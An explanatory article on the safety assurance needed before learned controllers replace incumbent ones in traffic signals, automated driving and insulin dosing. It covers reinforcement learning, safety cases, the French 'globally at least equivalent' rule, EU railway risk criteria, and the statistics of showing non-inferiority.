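# Replacing deployed controllers with learned ones in driving, traffic management and medicine: safety and assurance requirements

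## What does it mean to replace a deployed controller?

A controller is the person, rule set or program that turns observations of a physical process into actions on it. Drivers control cars, timing plans control traffic signals, and clinicians or programs inside a pump control how much insulin a patient receives. In all three fields, engineers now build controllers that learn their behaviour from data or by trial and error. A regulator, road agency or hospital then has to decide whether the learned controller may take over. Usually, it must be at least as good as the current controller. Applying this condition requires some terms from control engineering, machine learning and safety engineering.

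A controller's policy is its mapping from situations to actions. The incumbent is the controller now in operation, and the candidate is the one proposed to replace it.

### Incumbents and candidates

A policy is easiest to see in a traffic signal, because engineers have written it down. A fixed-time signal runs through preset greens whatever the traffic. A vehicle-actuated signal responds to detectors, following rules given in the US Federal Highway Administration's older handbook, the *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*. The green lasts at least a minimum time, typically 7 to 15 seconds on a major road with a speed limit of 40 mph or less. After that, arriving vehicles extend it. If no vehicle arrives within a set interval, the green ends (a "gap-out"). If vehicles keep arriving while traffic waits on a conflicting approach, the green ends at a preset maximum (a "max-out"). The maximum also limits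 the damage from a broken detector that registers cars endlessly. An incumbent contains many small provisions like this, and training a candidate to move traffic will not reproduce them unless the training includes such faults.

The candidate here is an adaptive signal, which keeps adjusting its timings to observed or predicted traffic. Adaptive signals need not use learning. SCOOT and SCATS, two widely used systems, adjust timings with traffic-flow models and detector data, and reinforcement learning is a newer way to get the same flexibility. Traffic engineers also use "controller" more narrowly than control engineers do. In the National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015), the current handbook, it means the hardware that runs the signal.

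Nobody can write down a human driver's policy in this way. The incumbent is also a whole population of drivers, some expert and some drunk or half asleep, so the comparison depends on which drivers one picks. The candidate is an automated driving system, which performs all the tactical and operational functions of driving while active, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. This means that it steers and brakes, and also chooses lanes and manoeuvres.

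In insulin dosing, a learned controller could replace either a clinician or an existing algorithm. Clinicians may set the doses in hospital, while in a closed-loop pump an algorithm adjusts delivery every 5 to 10 minutes using readings from a glucose sensor. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery in the management* describes the main types of algorithm. A proportional-integral-derivative controller responds to how far glucose is from its target, how much deviation has built up, and how fast glucose is changing. A model predictive controller forecasts glucose and sets the dose accordingly, allowing for insulin that is still active or not yet absorbed. Fuzzy logic controllers, the least common type, encode the reasoning of experienced practitioners as rules.

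Learned controllers have been tested against both clinicians and conventional algorithms, but what is tested is sometimes a program and a person together. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomised trials. In one, a machine-learning system recommended insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, while senior endocrinologists adjusted the doses in the comparison group. Physicians adopted 98.9% of the system's recommendations, so the program came close to being the controller. Another trial compared an adaptive calculator for mealtime doses with an ordinary one. Patients accepted 78.7% of the adaptive calculator's recommendations and 93.5% of the ordinary one's, so this trial tested the adaptive calculator together with a person who often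 overruled it.

### A policy in mathematical form

Reinforcement learning (RL) requires the control problem to be stated mathematically, usually as a Markov decision process. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) defines this process by a set of states $S$; a set of actions $A$; transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$, the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$; a reward $r$, a number that scores each step; and a discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action contain all the information needed to predict the next state.

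The expected return of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right],$$

the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, averaged over everything chance may bring while $\pi$ chooses the actions. RL is a family of methods for finding a policy with a high $J$.

Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, fill in the ingredients for a four-armed junction. Their state lists the number of vehicles in each approach lane and, for each movement that has a green, how long the green has lasted. An action picks which of eight compatible pairs of movements gets the next green. The reward is the negative sum of vehicle delays,

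$$r_t=-\sum_{v}\frac{d_v^t}{d_{\max}},$$

where $d_v^t$ is the delay of vehicle $v$ at time $t$ and $d_{\max}$ is 300 seconds. Three cars with delays of 30, 60 and 90 seconds give a reward of −0.6. With the discount factor at 0.99, a reward 100 decisions ahead counts for about 37% of the same reward now ($0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$).

Training used a traffic simulator, SUMO, instead of explicit transition probabilities. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, uses two neural networks. The actor, which holds the policy, assigns each action a probability, and the critic estimates the expected return from each state. After each simulated episode, the program compares each action's return with the critic's estimate, then raises the probability of actions that did better than estimated and lowers the rest. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more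 than about 20% in one update, which keeps training stable.

The learned policy cut average delay by 11 to 32%, depending on the movement, compared with an optimised actuated signal. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, Alsaqabi (2026) tested a similar method on a simulated junction using hourly traffic counts from Kuwait. Delay was 46% lower than with fixed-time control but only 34% lower than with actuated control, so the method looks better when compared with the weaker existing controller. Kwesiga and colleagues criticise many studies for using only the fixed-time comparison, although actuated control is the prevailing practice.

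Both results come from simulation, and Kwesiga and colleagues used a hypothetical junction and left driver behaviour at the simulator's default settings. A policy they trained on one pattern of trips performed worse when the pattern changed substantially. Training on diverse patterns largely fixed this, at least for the patterns they tried.

The reward has no term for collisions, and it penalizes holding one driver for 300 seconds exactly as much as holding ten drivers for 30 seconds each. The lane counts do not show an icy road or an approaching ambulance. A separate mechanism, action masking, prevents greens on conflicting movements by removing forbidden choices before the policy picks. A high return is therefore evidence about delay, and the case that the junction is safe has to rest mostly on other evidence.

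### Where the policy comes from

A controller can learn from its mistakes in a simulator without hurting anyone, but its policy will reflect any errors in the simulator. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* describes a medical simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova, introduced in 2008 with 300 virtual patients (100 each of adults, adolescents and children). The US Food and Drug Administration accepted it in place of preclinical trials for closed-loop insulin pumps.

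The second source is logged data, the records of what an incumbent did and what followed. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* presents GLUCOSE, a program that learned insulin dosing from the records of 5,228 patients. On 920 further patients, its mean estimated reward was 0.0, against −1.29 for the clinicians. The program's score is an estimate because the patients received their clinicians' doses, so the treatment it evaluates mostly did not happen. Whether the accuracy of such an estimate can be guaranteed is a hard statistical question.

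A controller can also learn in service, changing its policy from experience while it runs the real process. To learn this way, it must explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict well. An insulin pump, for example, would have to try out doses on the patient. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that exploratory actions on a real system usually have consequences, and that there is no separate environment for training.

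The alternative is to freeze the policy before release. A frozen policy still responds to its surroundings. For example, a traffic signal can still give a longer green to a longer queue, but the mapping from queue to green stays fixed. The policy on the street is therefore the one the engineers tested, whereas a policy that keeps learning in service may have changed since it passed its tests.

Many learned controllers are not trained with RL. Some are trained by imitation, in which a network learns to reproduce the decisions of another controller or a person. The Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas, one of the systems in the review by Rodrigues and colleagues, was trained to copy a conventional model predictive controller using about 4.5 million simulated days of that controller's operation. On identical inputs, the two differed by an average of 0.031 units of insulin per hour, and the network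 took 1.4 milliseconds per dose, compared with 8.3 for the original. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* suggests, based on this result, that machine learning may make proven control strategies more efficient in the near term rather than replace them. The copy need not be exact. In *Smart Imitator*, policies learned from clinicians' decisions in sepsis followed similar trends but recommended more vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

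A model predictive controller for insulin uses a known model, a set of equations for how glucose responds to insulin, to compute a good dose at each step, so it does not need trial and error. The hybrid closed-loop system in *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes* ran an algorithm of this type on a smartphone. This approach overlaps with RL, since in model-based RL the program first learns a model from data and then uses it to improve its policy.

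These distinctions affect what counts as evidence. Close agreement with the incumbent is good evidence for a candidate that is a copy, but much weaker evidence for one produced by RL, which is usually meant to depart from the incumbent where the incumbent was wrong. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports that its policy's daily doses had a mean absolute error of 1.10 units on the internal test records. That is reassuring about the risk of extreme doses, but it cannot show that the policy is better than the clinicians, because this measure counts every departure from their doses as an error.

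### Hazards, risk and the safety case

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as green lights on two crossing roads at once. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, so a rare event can still account for most of the risk if it kills people. A safety requirement is a condition that the controller must meet to keep risk acceptable.

A learned controller can trade a little safety for a little speed when safety is only a term in its reward, but not when safety is a requirement. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned policy that sets the electronic speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. As traffic slows towards a queue, US rules allow a step of at most 10 mph between successive signs, so the signs may read 70, 60, 50 but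 not 70, 50, 30. The reward included a safety term to encourage smooth steps, alongside terms for other goals. Because the policy might still break the rule, its designers added a mask that removes illegal speeds.

Assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that such requirements hold, and a safety case brings this evidence together. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. For the learned signal, one claim might be that it never shows conflicting greens. The argument would be that the mask permits only eight pairs of movements and that no pair contains conflicting movements. The evidence would be an inspection of the code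 and the test logs. The UN regulation on driverless systems of 24 June 2026 takes a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Inspecting code cannot establish a claim such as "no worse than the actuated signal". Lee and colleagues note that classical safety cases, in aviation or nuclear power, work down from a precise specification and a systematic search for hazards, while comparison with a baseline relies more on statistics. They add that the baseline itself has often never been formally certified. Their main subject is generative AI, whose abilities developers discover only after training. A small frozen network that picks among eight signal phases has a much narrower range of behaviour, but it still lacks a specification of the right action in each state.

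### Three kinds of replacement

When a machine replaces a human, the human has no code to inspect and no fixed behaviour to match, so the evidence for the machine has to come mainly from outcomes, such as crashes per mile or hours in a healthy glucose range. It also has to include a search for new hazards, because a machine may fail in situations that people handle without thinking, and an improved average can hide those failures.

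Engineers can compare a new controller with the one it replaces by feeding both the same inputs. The policy that sets speed limits on Interstate 24 replaced a rule-based algorithm in March 2024. For about two months beforehand it ran "open loop", receiving live sensor data while its decisions had no effect on the road. Such a trial shows what limits the policy would have set, but not how drivers would have reacted, since they never saw those limits.

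A new version of the same software seems to be the mildest kind of replacement, and the natural evidence for it is a test of whatever changed. The Nashville team had put 16 releases through its testing process by December 2024. Each new version runs for about a month on live data before the state transport department checks it against a list of required behaviours. In a medical example from Rodrigues and colleagues, developers shrank the neural network of an insulin controller from about 3,500 kilobytes to 11. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of the small doses that the new network commanded were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's, and the doses did not differ when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, where an overdose does most harm. The trial of the device had only six participants, so nearly all the assurance about the change comes from that comparison of doses.

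A small change in version number can hide a large change in a learned controller's behavior. An engineer who edits one timing rule knows which rule to retest, but retraining a network can alter its response to any input, including inputs that nobody thought to test. A minor release may therefore need much of the evidence required for a new design. The problem is greatest for controllers that learn in service, because every update creates a new version that goes into use without a testing period.

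## Why must a new controller be at least as good as the one in operation?

Many safety rules compare a new controller with an existing one rather than with a fixed limit, such as a maximum number of deaths per million hours. In the United States, a manufacturer can bring many medical devices to market by showing "substantial equivalence" to one already on sale. In France, the transport code requires a driverless bus or delivery service to be at least as safe as comparable existing services.

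### Arguments for the comparison

The people a controller harms often had no say in its introduction. A cyclist riding beside a driverless shuttle, unlike its passengers, did not choose to be exposed to it. If the shuttle is more dangerous than the bus it replaced, the cyclist bears extra risk so that the bus company can save money. This argument is weaker for an insulin pump, because its user carries most of the risk and may reasonably accept a little more of it for an easier life. The argument also does not favour existing controllers as such, since the cyclist never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either. It supports the narrower rule that a replacement should not leave bystanders worse off than they are now. A replacement could break this rule and still pass a test based on average harm to everyone.

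The controller in operation also has a record. Ten years of accident reports show most of what can go wrong with a bus service, whereas a learned controller that has only run in simulation may be far more dangerous than its developers estimate. This is a reason to require more evidence for the new controller, but not a lower level of risk. EU railway law also treats novelty as a reason for closer assessment. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), a company that wants to make a change affecting railway safety must decide whether the change is significant enough to need a full risk assessment. One of the six criteria is novelty, both to the railway industry and to the company, so a controller with a long record elsewhere can still count as new.

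A third argument is that a fleet running one policy can make the same mistake wherever the same situation arises, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. Suppose each of 1,000 traffic signals has a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, there is one failure a day on average, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in ten million. If they instead fail only through a shared software fault that appears on 0.1% of days, the average is the same, but all 1,000 signals fail together about once every three years. With $N$ signals and a failure probability $p$, the variance of the daily count is $Np(1-p)$ in the first case and $N^2p(1-p)$ in the second, which is 1,000 times as large in this example.

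Since the average is the same, the argument works only if 1,000 simultaneous failures are worse than 1,000 scattered ones. This is plausible for a city's signals, because the police cannot direct traffic at every junction at once. Copying also has an advantage, because engineers who find the fault can correct it in every signal with one update, which nobody can do for human drivers.

Switching off a bad controller does not undo the deaths it caused, which is a good reason to introduce a new one in small, reversible steps. Under the railway regulation, a change is more significant if the company cannot monitor it in service or cannot return to the previous system. A city can quickly return to its old signal timing plans if it has kept them, but a bus company that has dismissed its drivers cannot quickly go back to human driving. Deaths caused by the existing controller are also permanent,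 so the risk of irreversible harm is a poor reason to keep it if it is more dangerous than the new one.

Public acceptance is the weakest of these grounds. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME »* (2025), a guide from the French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, tells developers of innovative automated services to allow for society's sensitivity to accidents involving them. Its counterpart for trams and metros, STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), cites media impact as one reason to treat derailments and fires separately from accidents to individuals. But public reaction does not measure harm, and it could equally justify rejecting a system that saves lives. It is a stronger reason if an early accident might lead a government to ban a technology that would later have prevented many others, but this argument depends on predicting how the government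 would respond.

None of these arguments shows that parity is exactly the right threshold. A practical reason to choose it is that people who disagree about how many road deaths are acceptable can still agree that there should be no more than there are now.

### How the French rule states the test

The French principle is GAME, short for *globalement au moins équivalent*, or "globally at least equivalent". STRMTG's *Principe « GAME »* (2011) explains an earlier version, from a 2003 decree on trams and metros. The decree required the overall safety of every new or modified system to be at least equal to the existing level, or to that of existing systems providing comparable services. Article R. 3152-2 of the transport code now applies the principle to automated road transport. The article adds that the comparison must take account of current good engineering practice, experience with the comparable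 systems, and reasonably foreseeable traffic conditions on the route. The principle protects users, operating staff and third parties such as pedestrians.

The article covers services that carry passengers or goods along predefined routes or within predefined zones, so it does not apply to a private car that can go anywhere. The whole service must be safe, including the vehicles, the technical installations, the route, and the rules for operation and maintenance. Vehicles need type approval first, but STRMTG does not accept this as a substitute for demonstrating the safety of the whole service, because type approval covers only the vehicle. A state-approved independent body evaluates the developer's demonstration. The guide is not binding, but a developer who follows it is presumed to comply with the principle.

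#### What "globally" permits

The word "globally" allows a developer to make up for a weakness in one place with a strength in another. For example, if a shuttle's sensors cover the area behind it poorly, the operator might forbid reversing while passengers are nearby. The developer has to justify the trade-off. The analysis starts with each feared event separately, such as a fire or a collision, and trade-offs between events are considered only where protection against one of them falls short.

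STRMTG's guide for trams and metros is stricter because it does not let a developer offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments, with a lower risk of individual ones, such as hitting a pedestrian. The 2025 road guide has no such rule, though it asks developers to consider how acceptable society finds particular types of event.

Both guides exclude one kind of gain altogether, namely the accidents avoided because travellers leave their cars for the new service. Suppose a shuttle causes 1.2 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres, the bus it replaces causes 1.0, and private cars cause 5.0. If 30% of the shuttle's passengers used to drive and the rest took the bus, their previous average risk was

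$$0.7\times 1.0+0.3\times 5.0=2.2,$$

which is nearly double the shuttle's. The shuttle still fails a comparison with the bus. STRMTG argues that counting such gains would inevitably level down the safety of future systems, presumably because almost any tram looks safe next to a car. The cost of this policy is that the test can reject a service that would have reduced the total number of deaths.

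#### How developers show equivalence

Equivalence means that safety must not decline, but the required level rises as engineering practice improves. A developer who copies an older service must identify where practice has since improved and justify any remaining gap. The applicable standards are those in force when the independent body approves the preliminary safety file, so they stay fixed while the developer builds the service.

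An operator who changes one component must show that the whole service remains safe. If the change does not affect the safety evaluation, an analysis showing this is enough, but such an analysis would be hard to write for a retrained neural network.

Developers demonstrate safety for each hazard separately, using one or more of three methods. Compliance takes priority over the other two. Developers must follow any regulation that covers the hazard, and meeting a recognised technical standard that covers it is normally enough to demonstrate safety for that hazard.

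If no regulation or standard applies, the developer may compare the service with an existing one, which STRMTG calls the approach by differences. The choice of reference decides how safe the new service has to be, so it comes with several conditions:

- The reference must have run for at least two years with good results.
- It must operate in France or, failing that, in another EU country or a state with equivalent safety rules.
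- It must do a comparable job under comparable operating conditions.
- It must not have shown a safety deficiency in service, since matching an unsatisfactory system cannot justify opening a new one.

The developer then lists the differences between the two services, argues that the list is complete, and shows for each difference that safety has not dropped. Subsystems may have different references, but STRMTG recommends using as few as possible because the subsystems also have to work safely together.

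A further condition, which matters greatly for learned controllers, is that the reference system for an automated road service must be another automated road service. A developer cannot simply take a bus with a human driver as the reference and list the differences. Exceptions are possible for components that the service shares with other kinds of transport, if the independent body agrees.

The third way is a detailed risk analysis, which Article R. 3152-2 provides for where no comparable system exists. A developer may also choose it over a comparison. The developer lists the service's functions, its safe states (such as standing still at the kerb) and its possible hazards. For each hazard, they look for a recognised standard from another field, such as a railway standard on fire protection, and check that it suits the new setting.

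Where no outside standard fits, the developer sets an explicit target, which may be qualitative or a maximum number of events per kilometre or per hour for each level of severity. The target has to draw on accident statistics and experience from other kinds of transport already in service, with a margin for novelty and public sensitivity. The comparison can therefore include human drivers again, through their accident statistics. Engineers then divide the target among functions and components. They have to consider both breakdowns and wrong behaviour when nothing has broken, and most mistakes of a learned policy would be of the second kind.

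### A worked example

Suppose the town of Valbrun wants to replace the buses on a 6-kilometre line between its station and its hospital with six driverless shuttles. The supplier has run the same shuttle model in another French town for three years without a serious accident. That service avoids roundabouts, but the Valbrun line crosses one, and the supplier has trained a policy to decide when to enter it.

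| Hazard | Way of showing safety | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| A door traps a passenger | Compliance | The door meets a recognised standard |
| A remote operator reacts too late to a stranded shuttle | Comparison by differences | Reactions are as fast as in the other town, although each operator there watches four shuttles and in Valbrun six |
| A shuttle pulls out in front of a car at the roundabout | Detailed risk analysis | The risk stays below an explicit target |

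Suppose that buses in similar towns have 2 injury accidents per million kilometres, 0.5 of them at roundabouts. The developer halves both figures to allow for novelty, so the roundabout target is 0.25 per million kilometres. If the shuttles together cover 300,000 kilometres a year, that allows 0.075 injury accidents a year at the roundabout, or one in about 13 years. The engineers might allocate 0.10 of the 0.25 to failures to detect a vehicle, 0.10 to misjudged gaps and 0.05 to faulty brakes or steering. The learned policy would then have to keep injury accidents caused by misjudged gaps to at most 0.10 per million kilometres. A few months of trial running could not confirm such a low rate, so much of the evidence has to come from simulation and track tests.

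According to the analysis, the shuttle also brakes harder than a human driver when someone steps into the road. Standing passengers would suffer 0.6 injuries per million kilometres from falls, compared with 0.4 on the buses. Valbrun could try to justify this by pointing to fewer collisions with pedestrians, but it would be simpler to require everyone to sit, if that brings the figure below 0.4. The town is not allowed to count the car commuters it hopes to attract.

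Valbrun must also analyse the route, because STRMTG regards every route as unique and does not accept another as a reference. The analysts find a hedge that hides cyclists approaching the roundabout. The town removes the hedge and lowers the speed limit nearby, which makes the service safer without changing the learned policy.

### Other ways to set the required level

The European Commission's railway regulation similarly lets the company proposing a change choose between codes of practice, a reference system and explicit risk estimation. The independent assessor may not impose one of these, whereas the French road guide gives priority to compliance. A reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. A signalling system from 1970 with a perfect safety record could therefore be unusable as a reference if its design would no longer be approved.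 The new system must also be similar to the reference in its functions, interfaces, operation and environment. Where the two differ, the company must show at least the same level of safety or add further safety measures.

As amended in 2015, the regulation also sets absolute failure-rate targets for electrical, electronic and programmable equipment. ERA, the EU's railway agency, says these targets should help member states recognise one another's approvals. If the failure of a function could lead directly to an accident that typically affects many people and causes multiple deaths, the company need not reduce the risk further once it has shown a failure rate of at most $10^{-9}$ per operating hour. For an accident that typically affects very few people but kills at least one, the limit is $10^{-7}$. In continuous operation, these rates correspond to one failure in about 114,000 years and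 one in about 1,140 years.

Even these fixed numbers depend partly on the present level of safety. A country may demand a stricter target to maintain its existing level, and a company may use a looser target for a specific hazard if it shows that the existing level will be maintained.

Failure rates are a better measure of a component that wears out than of a policy that makes bad decisions. The regulation separately defines a systematic failure as one that recurs under a particular combination of inputs or conditions, and companies must control the faults behind such failures through their safety and quality processes. A frozen network's mistakes are mostly systematic, because every copy tends to repeat them on the same input. A very low failure rate for the computer that runs the network is therefore little evidence about the policy.

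Under the principle of minimum endogenous mortality, which originated in Germany, a new technical system should not noticeably increase the death rate of the age group with the lowest rate. In developed countries, that group is children between about 5 and 15, for whom engineers conventionally assume $2\times10^{-4}$ deaths per person per year. The usual limit for one system is a twentieth of that rate, $10^{-5}$, because each person is exposed to many technical systems at once.

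A fixed limit on risk can be far stricter than parity with the controller in operation. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes a speech in which Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road-safety agency, put the country's road deaths in 2015 at 35,200. With about 321 million inhabitants, that is $1.1\times10^{-4}$ deaths per person per year, or 11 times the limit of $10^{-5}$.

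British safety law uses a different test: those who create a risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable". They have to keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents is worth. Suppose fitting an extra camera to each of 200 shuttles would cost £200,000 in total and prevent one death over the fleet's life. If the government values preventing a death at £2 million, the operator has to fit the cameras, even if the shuttles are already much safer than the buses they replaced. The calculation is harder for a learned policy, because developers can nearly always train it for longer but don't know beforehand how much safer that will make it.

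*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, 2017) sets out ethical rules from a commission appointed by Germany's transport minister. According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, the commission found automated driving to be an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers (a "positive balance of risk"). This criterion requires an improvement, whereas GAME also allows equal safety. Read literally, it would approve a fleet that crashed half as often but killed twice as many people, so the balance has to weight accidents by severity.

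The tests can give different results for the same candidate. The table shows their results for an automated fleet whose safety record exactly matches that of American drivers in 2015.

| Test | Would the fleet pass? |
|---|---|
| At least as safe as a reference system | Yes, if human driving is an acceptable reference |
| Positive balance of risk | No, because it brings no improvement |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | No, if it replaces all driving |
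| As low as reasonably practicable | Only if every further safety measure would cost grossly more than it is worth |
| Failure-rate target | Unknown, because crash totals do not reveal how often equipment fails |

### Objections and replies

A poor incumbent makes the test easy to pass. A new controller can easily beat a signal that still runs on timings from the 1990s, and the imaginary American fleet would pass while killing 35,200 people a year. The French and EU rules partly address this by excluding references with a bad record or an outdated design, but these exclusions work less well when the incumbent is the whole population of human drivers. Regulators can pick a better reference, such as the "competent and careful human driver" in some rules on automated driving, but two regulators that both require "at least as good" can then demand very different levels of safety because they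 chose different references.

Others object that a strict test keeps life-saving systems off the road. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, used a model of US road deaths to compare allowing automated cars on sale when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not reduce long-term deaths under any of the conditions they explored, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. In the short term, early release saved more lives under nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

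This is a strong argument against waiting for near-perfection, but not against requiring parity with the average driver, since a car that is 10% safer already meets that requirement. A 10% improvement also cannot save that many lives by itself. Applied to all US driving at once, it would have prevented about 3,520 of the 35,200 deaths a year, or 176,000 over 50 years. Leaving aside growth in traffic, the larger totals must come from cars that keep improving after release. The case for early release therefore weakens if developers stop improving the cars or release updates that make them worse.

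The objection is stronger against requiring proof that the new controller is at least as good. A fleet may be 10% safer for years before anyone can demonstrate it, and people die in the meantime. Testers can shorten the wait by accepting a non-inferiority margin, a small shortfall they agree in advance to tolerate, but they then risk approving a slightly worse controller.

A new controller can be safer on average and still make one group worse off. Suppose human drivers in a city seriously injure 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, while an automated fleet doing the same driving would injure 50 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total injuries would fall by 20%, but pedestrians, who did not choose the change and gain least from it, would face 50% more risk.

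Article R. 3152-2 names users, staff and third parties, but it requires equivalence in the global level of safety. This wording does not clearly forbid a system that makes passengers safer but pedestrians less safe. Examining each feared event separately should at least reveal the added risk to pedestrians, which the developer would then have to justify.

A regulator could instead require that no group be worse off. With enough groups, however, almost no candidate would pass. If a regulator divided road users into 20 groups and the candidate were exactly as safe as the incumbent for each, about ten groups would appear worse off by chance. To make the rule workable, the regulator would name a few groups before seeing the data, such as pedestrians, cyclists and children, and allow for chance when checking each one.

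If every controller must be at least as safe as its predecessor, each improvement makes the requirement stricter for the next candidate. A very safe incumbent could then block a candidate that is slightly more dangerous but cheap enough to serve many more people. The railway regulation limits this effect in two ways. A company need not analyse a risk further if it is so small that no additional measure would be reasonable, and a country recognising another's approval normally cannot demand more than the failure-rate targets. Recognised standards may have a similar effect under GAME, since a developer who meets them normally needs no further justification, even if some existing service is safer.

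The standard can also fall gradually if each controller is compared only with the one it replaces. Most tests can't detect a 3% increase in harm, but if each of ten successive updates causes 3% more harm than the version before it, the last causes 34% more than the original ($1.03^{10}\approx1.34$). The railway regulation guards against this by requiring a company to consider a new change together with recent safety-related changes that it had judged insignificant. Developers of learned controllers could do something similar by comparing each release with a fixed early version as well as with the one before it.

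## How much evidence shows that a new controller is no worse?

Serious harms are so rare that a dangerous controller and a safe one can have the same record for years. Valbrun's shuttles, in the example above, had a target of 0.075 injury accidents a year at the roundabout. If their true rate were five times higher, they would still have a 69% chance of having no injury accidents in the first year. The town can calculate how much accident-free operation it would need as evidence that the shuttles are safe enough, but this is usually more than a trial can provide.

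### What a clean record proves

Suppose that harmful events occur independently of one another at a constant rate $\lambda$ per unit of exposure, which may be a mile, an hour or a dose. The number of events in an exposure $n$ then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is

$$P(0)=e^{-\lambda n}.$$

By convention, testers reject any rate that would have given a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting $e^{-\lambda n}=0.05$ gives

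$$\lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

So after $n$ miles without an event, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, made this calculation for American road deaths, which stood at 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, an automated fleet would have to drive

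$$n=\frac{2.996}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

without killing anyone. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Commoner events need less driving: 3.9 million clean miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 and had been in 11 crashes. (Waymo, which grew out of that project, now has a far longer record.)

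The 275 million miles are a minimum because they are enough only if there are no deaths, and even a fleet safer than human drivers would often fail that test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would expect three deaths over that distance, so it has only a 5% chance of having none. A fleet twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. If one death occurs, the upper limit on the death rate rises to about $4.74/n$ and the required distance to 435 million miles.

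Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher quoted in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), points out that the calculation also assumes that the system and the way it is used stay the same over all the miles counted. A developer who updates the software every month has, strictly speaking, only a month of evidence about each version. A thousand trips round the same loop in fine weather also provide less evidence than a thousand different trips.

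### Testing for "no worse"

Once events have occurred under both controllers, the tester has two counts to compare. Let $\lambda_C$ be the candidate's event rate and $\lambda_I$ the incumbent's. In a non-inferiority test, the tester first fixes a margin $m$, the largest proportional increase in harm that would still be tolerable. The starting assumption is that the candidate is worse than this, $\lambda_C\ge(1+m)\lambda_I$, and the data have to overturn it. With equal exposure and counts $x_C$ and $x_I$, the tester declares the candidate non-inferior if

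$$\ln\frac{x_C}{x_I}+1.645\sqrt{\frac{1}{x_C}+\frac{1}{x_I}}<\ln(1+m).$$

The first term estimates the logarithm of the ratio of the two rates, and the square root is the standard error of that estimate. With the factor 1.645, a candidate that is worse by exactly the margin has at most a 5% chance of being approved.

An ordinary significance test assumes that the two rates are equal, so it is a poor way to show equivalence. Suppose each controller runs for a million hours, with 20 events under the incumbent and 26 under the candidate. The difference is not statistically significant (the one-sided p-value is about 0.19), and a supplier might report "no difference". But the 95% upper limit on the ratio of the rates is 2.1, so the candidate could be causing events at twice the incumbent's rate. If the candidate's true rate were 30% higher, a trial of this size would detect the difference only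 about 22% of the time. A supplier could make a finding of "no difference" even more likely by running a shorter trial.

#### A worked example

Suppose the two controllers are in fact equally safe. How long must the trial be to have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority? If each arm of the trial has $d$ events, the standard error is $\sqrt{2/d}$. The margin on the logarithmic scale must cover 1.645 standard errors for the 5% error limit and another 0.842 for the 80% power, so

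$$\ln(1+m)=(1.645+0.842)\sqrt{\frac{2}{d}},\qquad d=\frac{2\,(1.645+0.842)^2}{[\ln(1+m)]^2}\approx\frac{12.4}{[\ln(1+m)]^2}.$$

The table shows this as operating time for a harm that occurs 20 times per million hours. The last column is based on 1,000 units running continuously in each arm.

| Margin | Events per arm | Hours per arm | Duration with 1,000 units per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,360 | 68 million | 7.8 years |
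| 25% | about 250 | 12.5 million | 1.4 years |
| 50% | about 75 | 3.8 million | 5 months |

Testing road deaths against the 10% margin would take about 125 billion miles per arm. All American drivers cover that distance in roughly two weeks, but about 1,360 people would die in each arm before the test ended. This is a strong argument against requiring proof from deaths alone.

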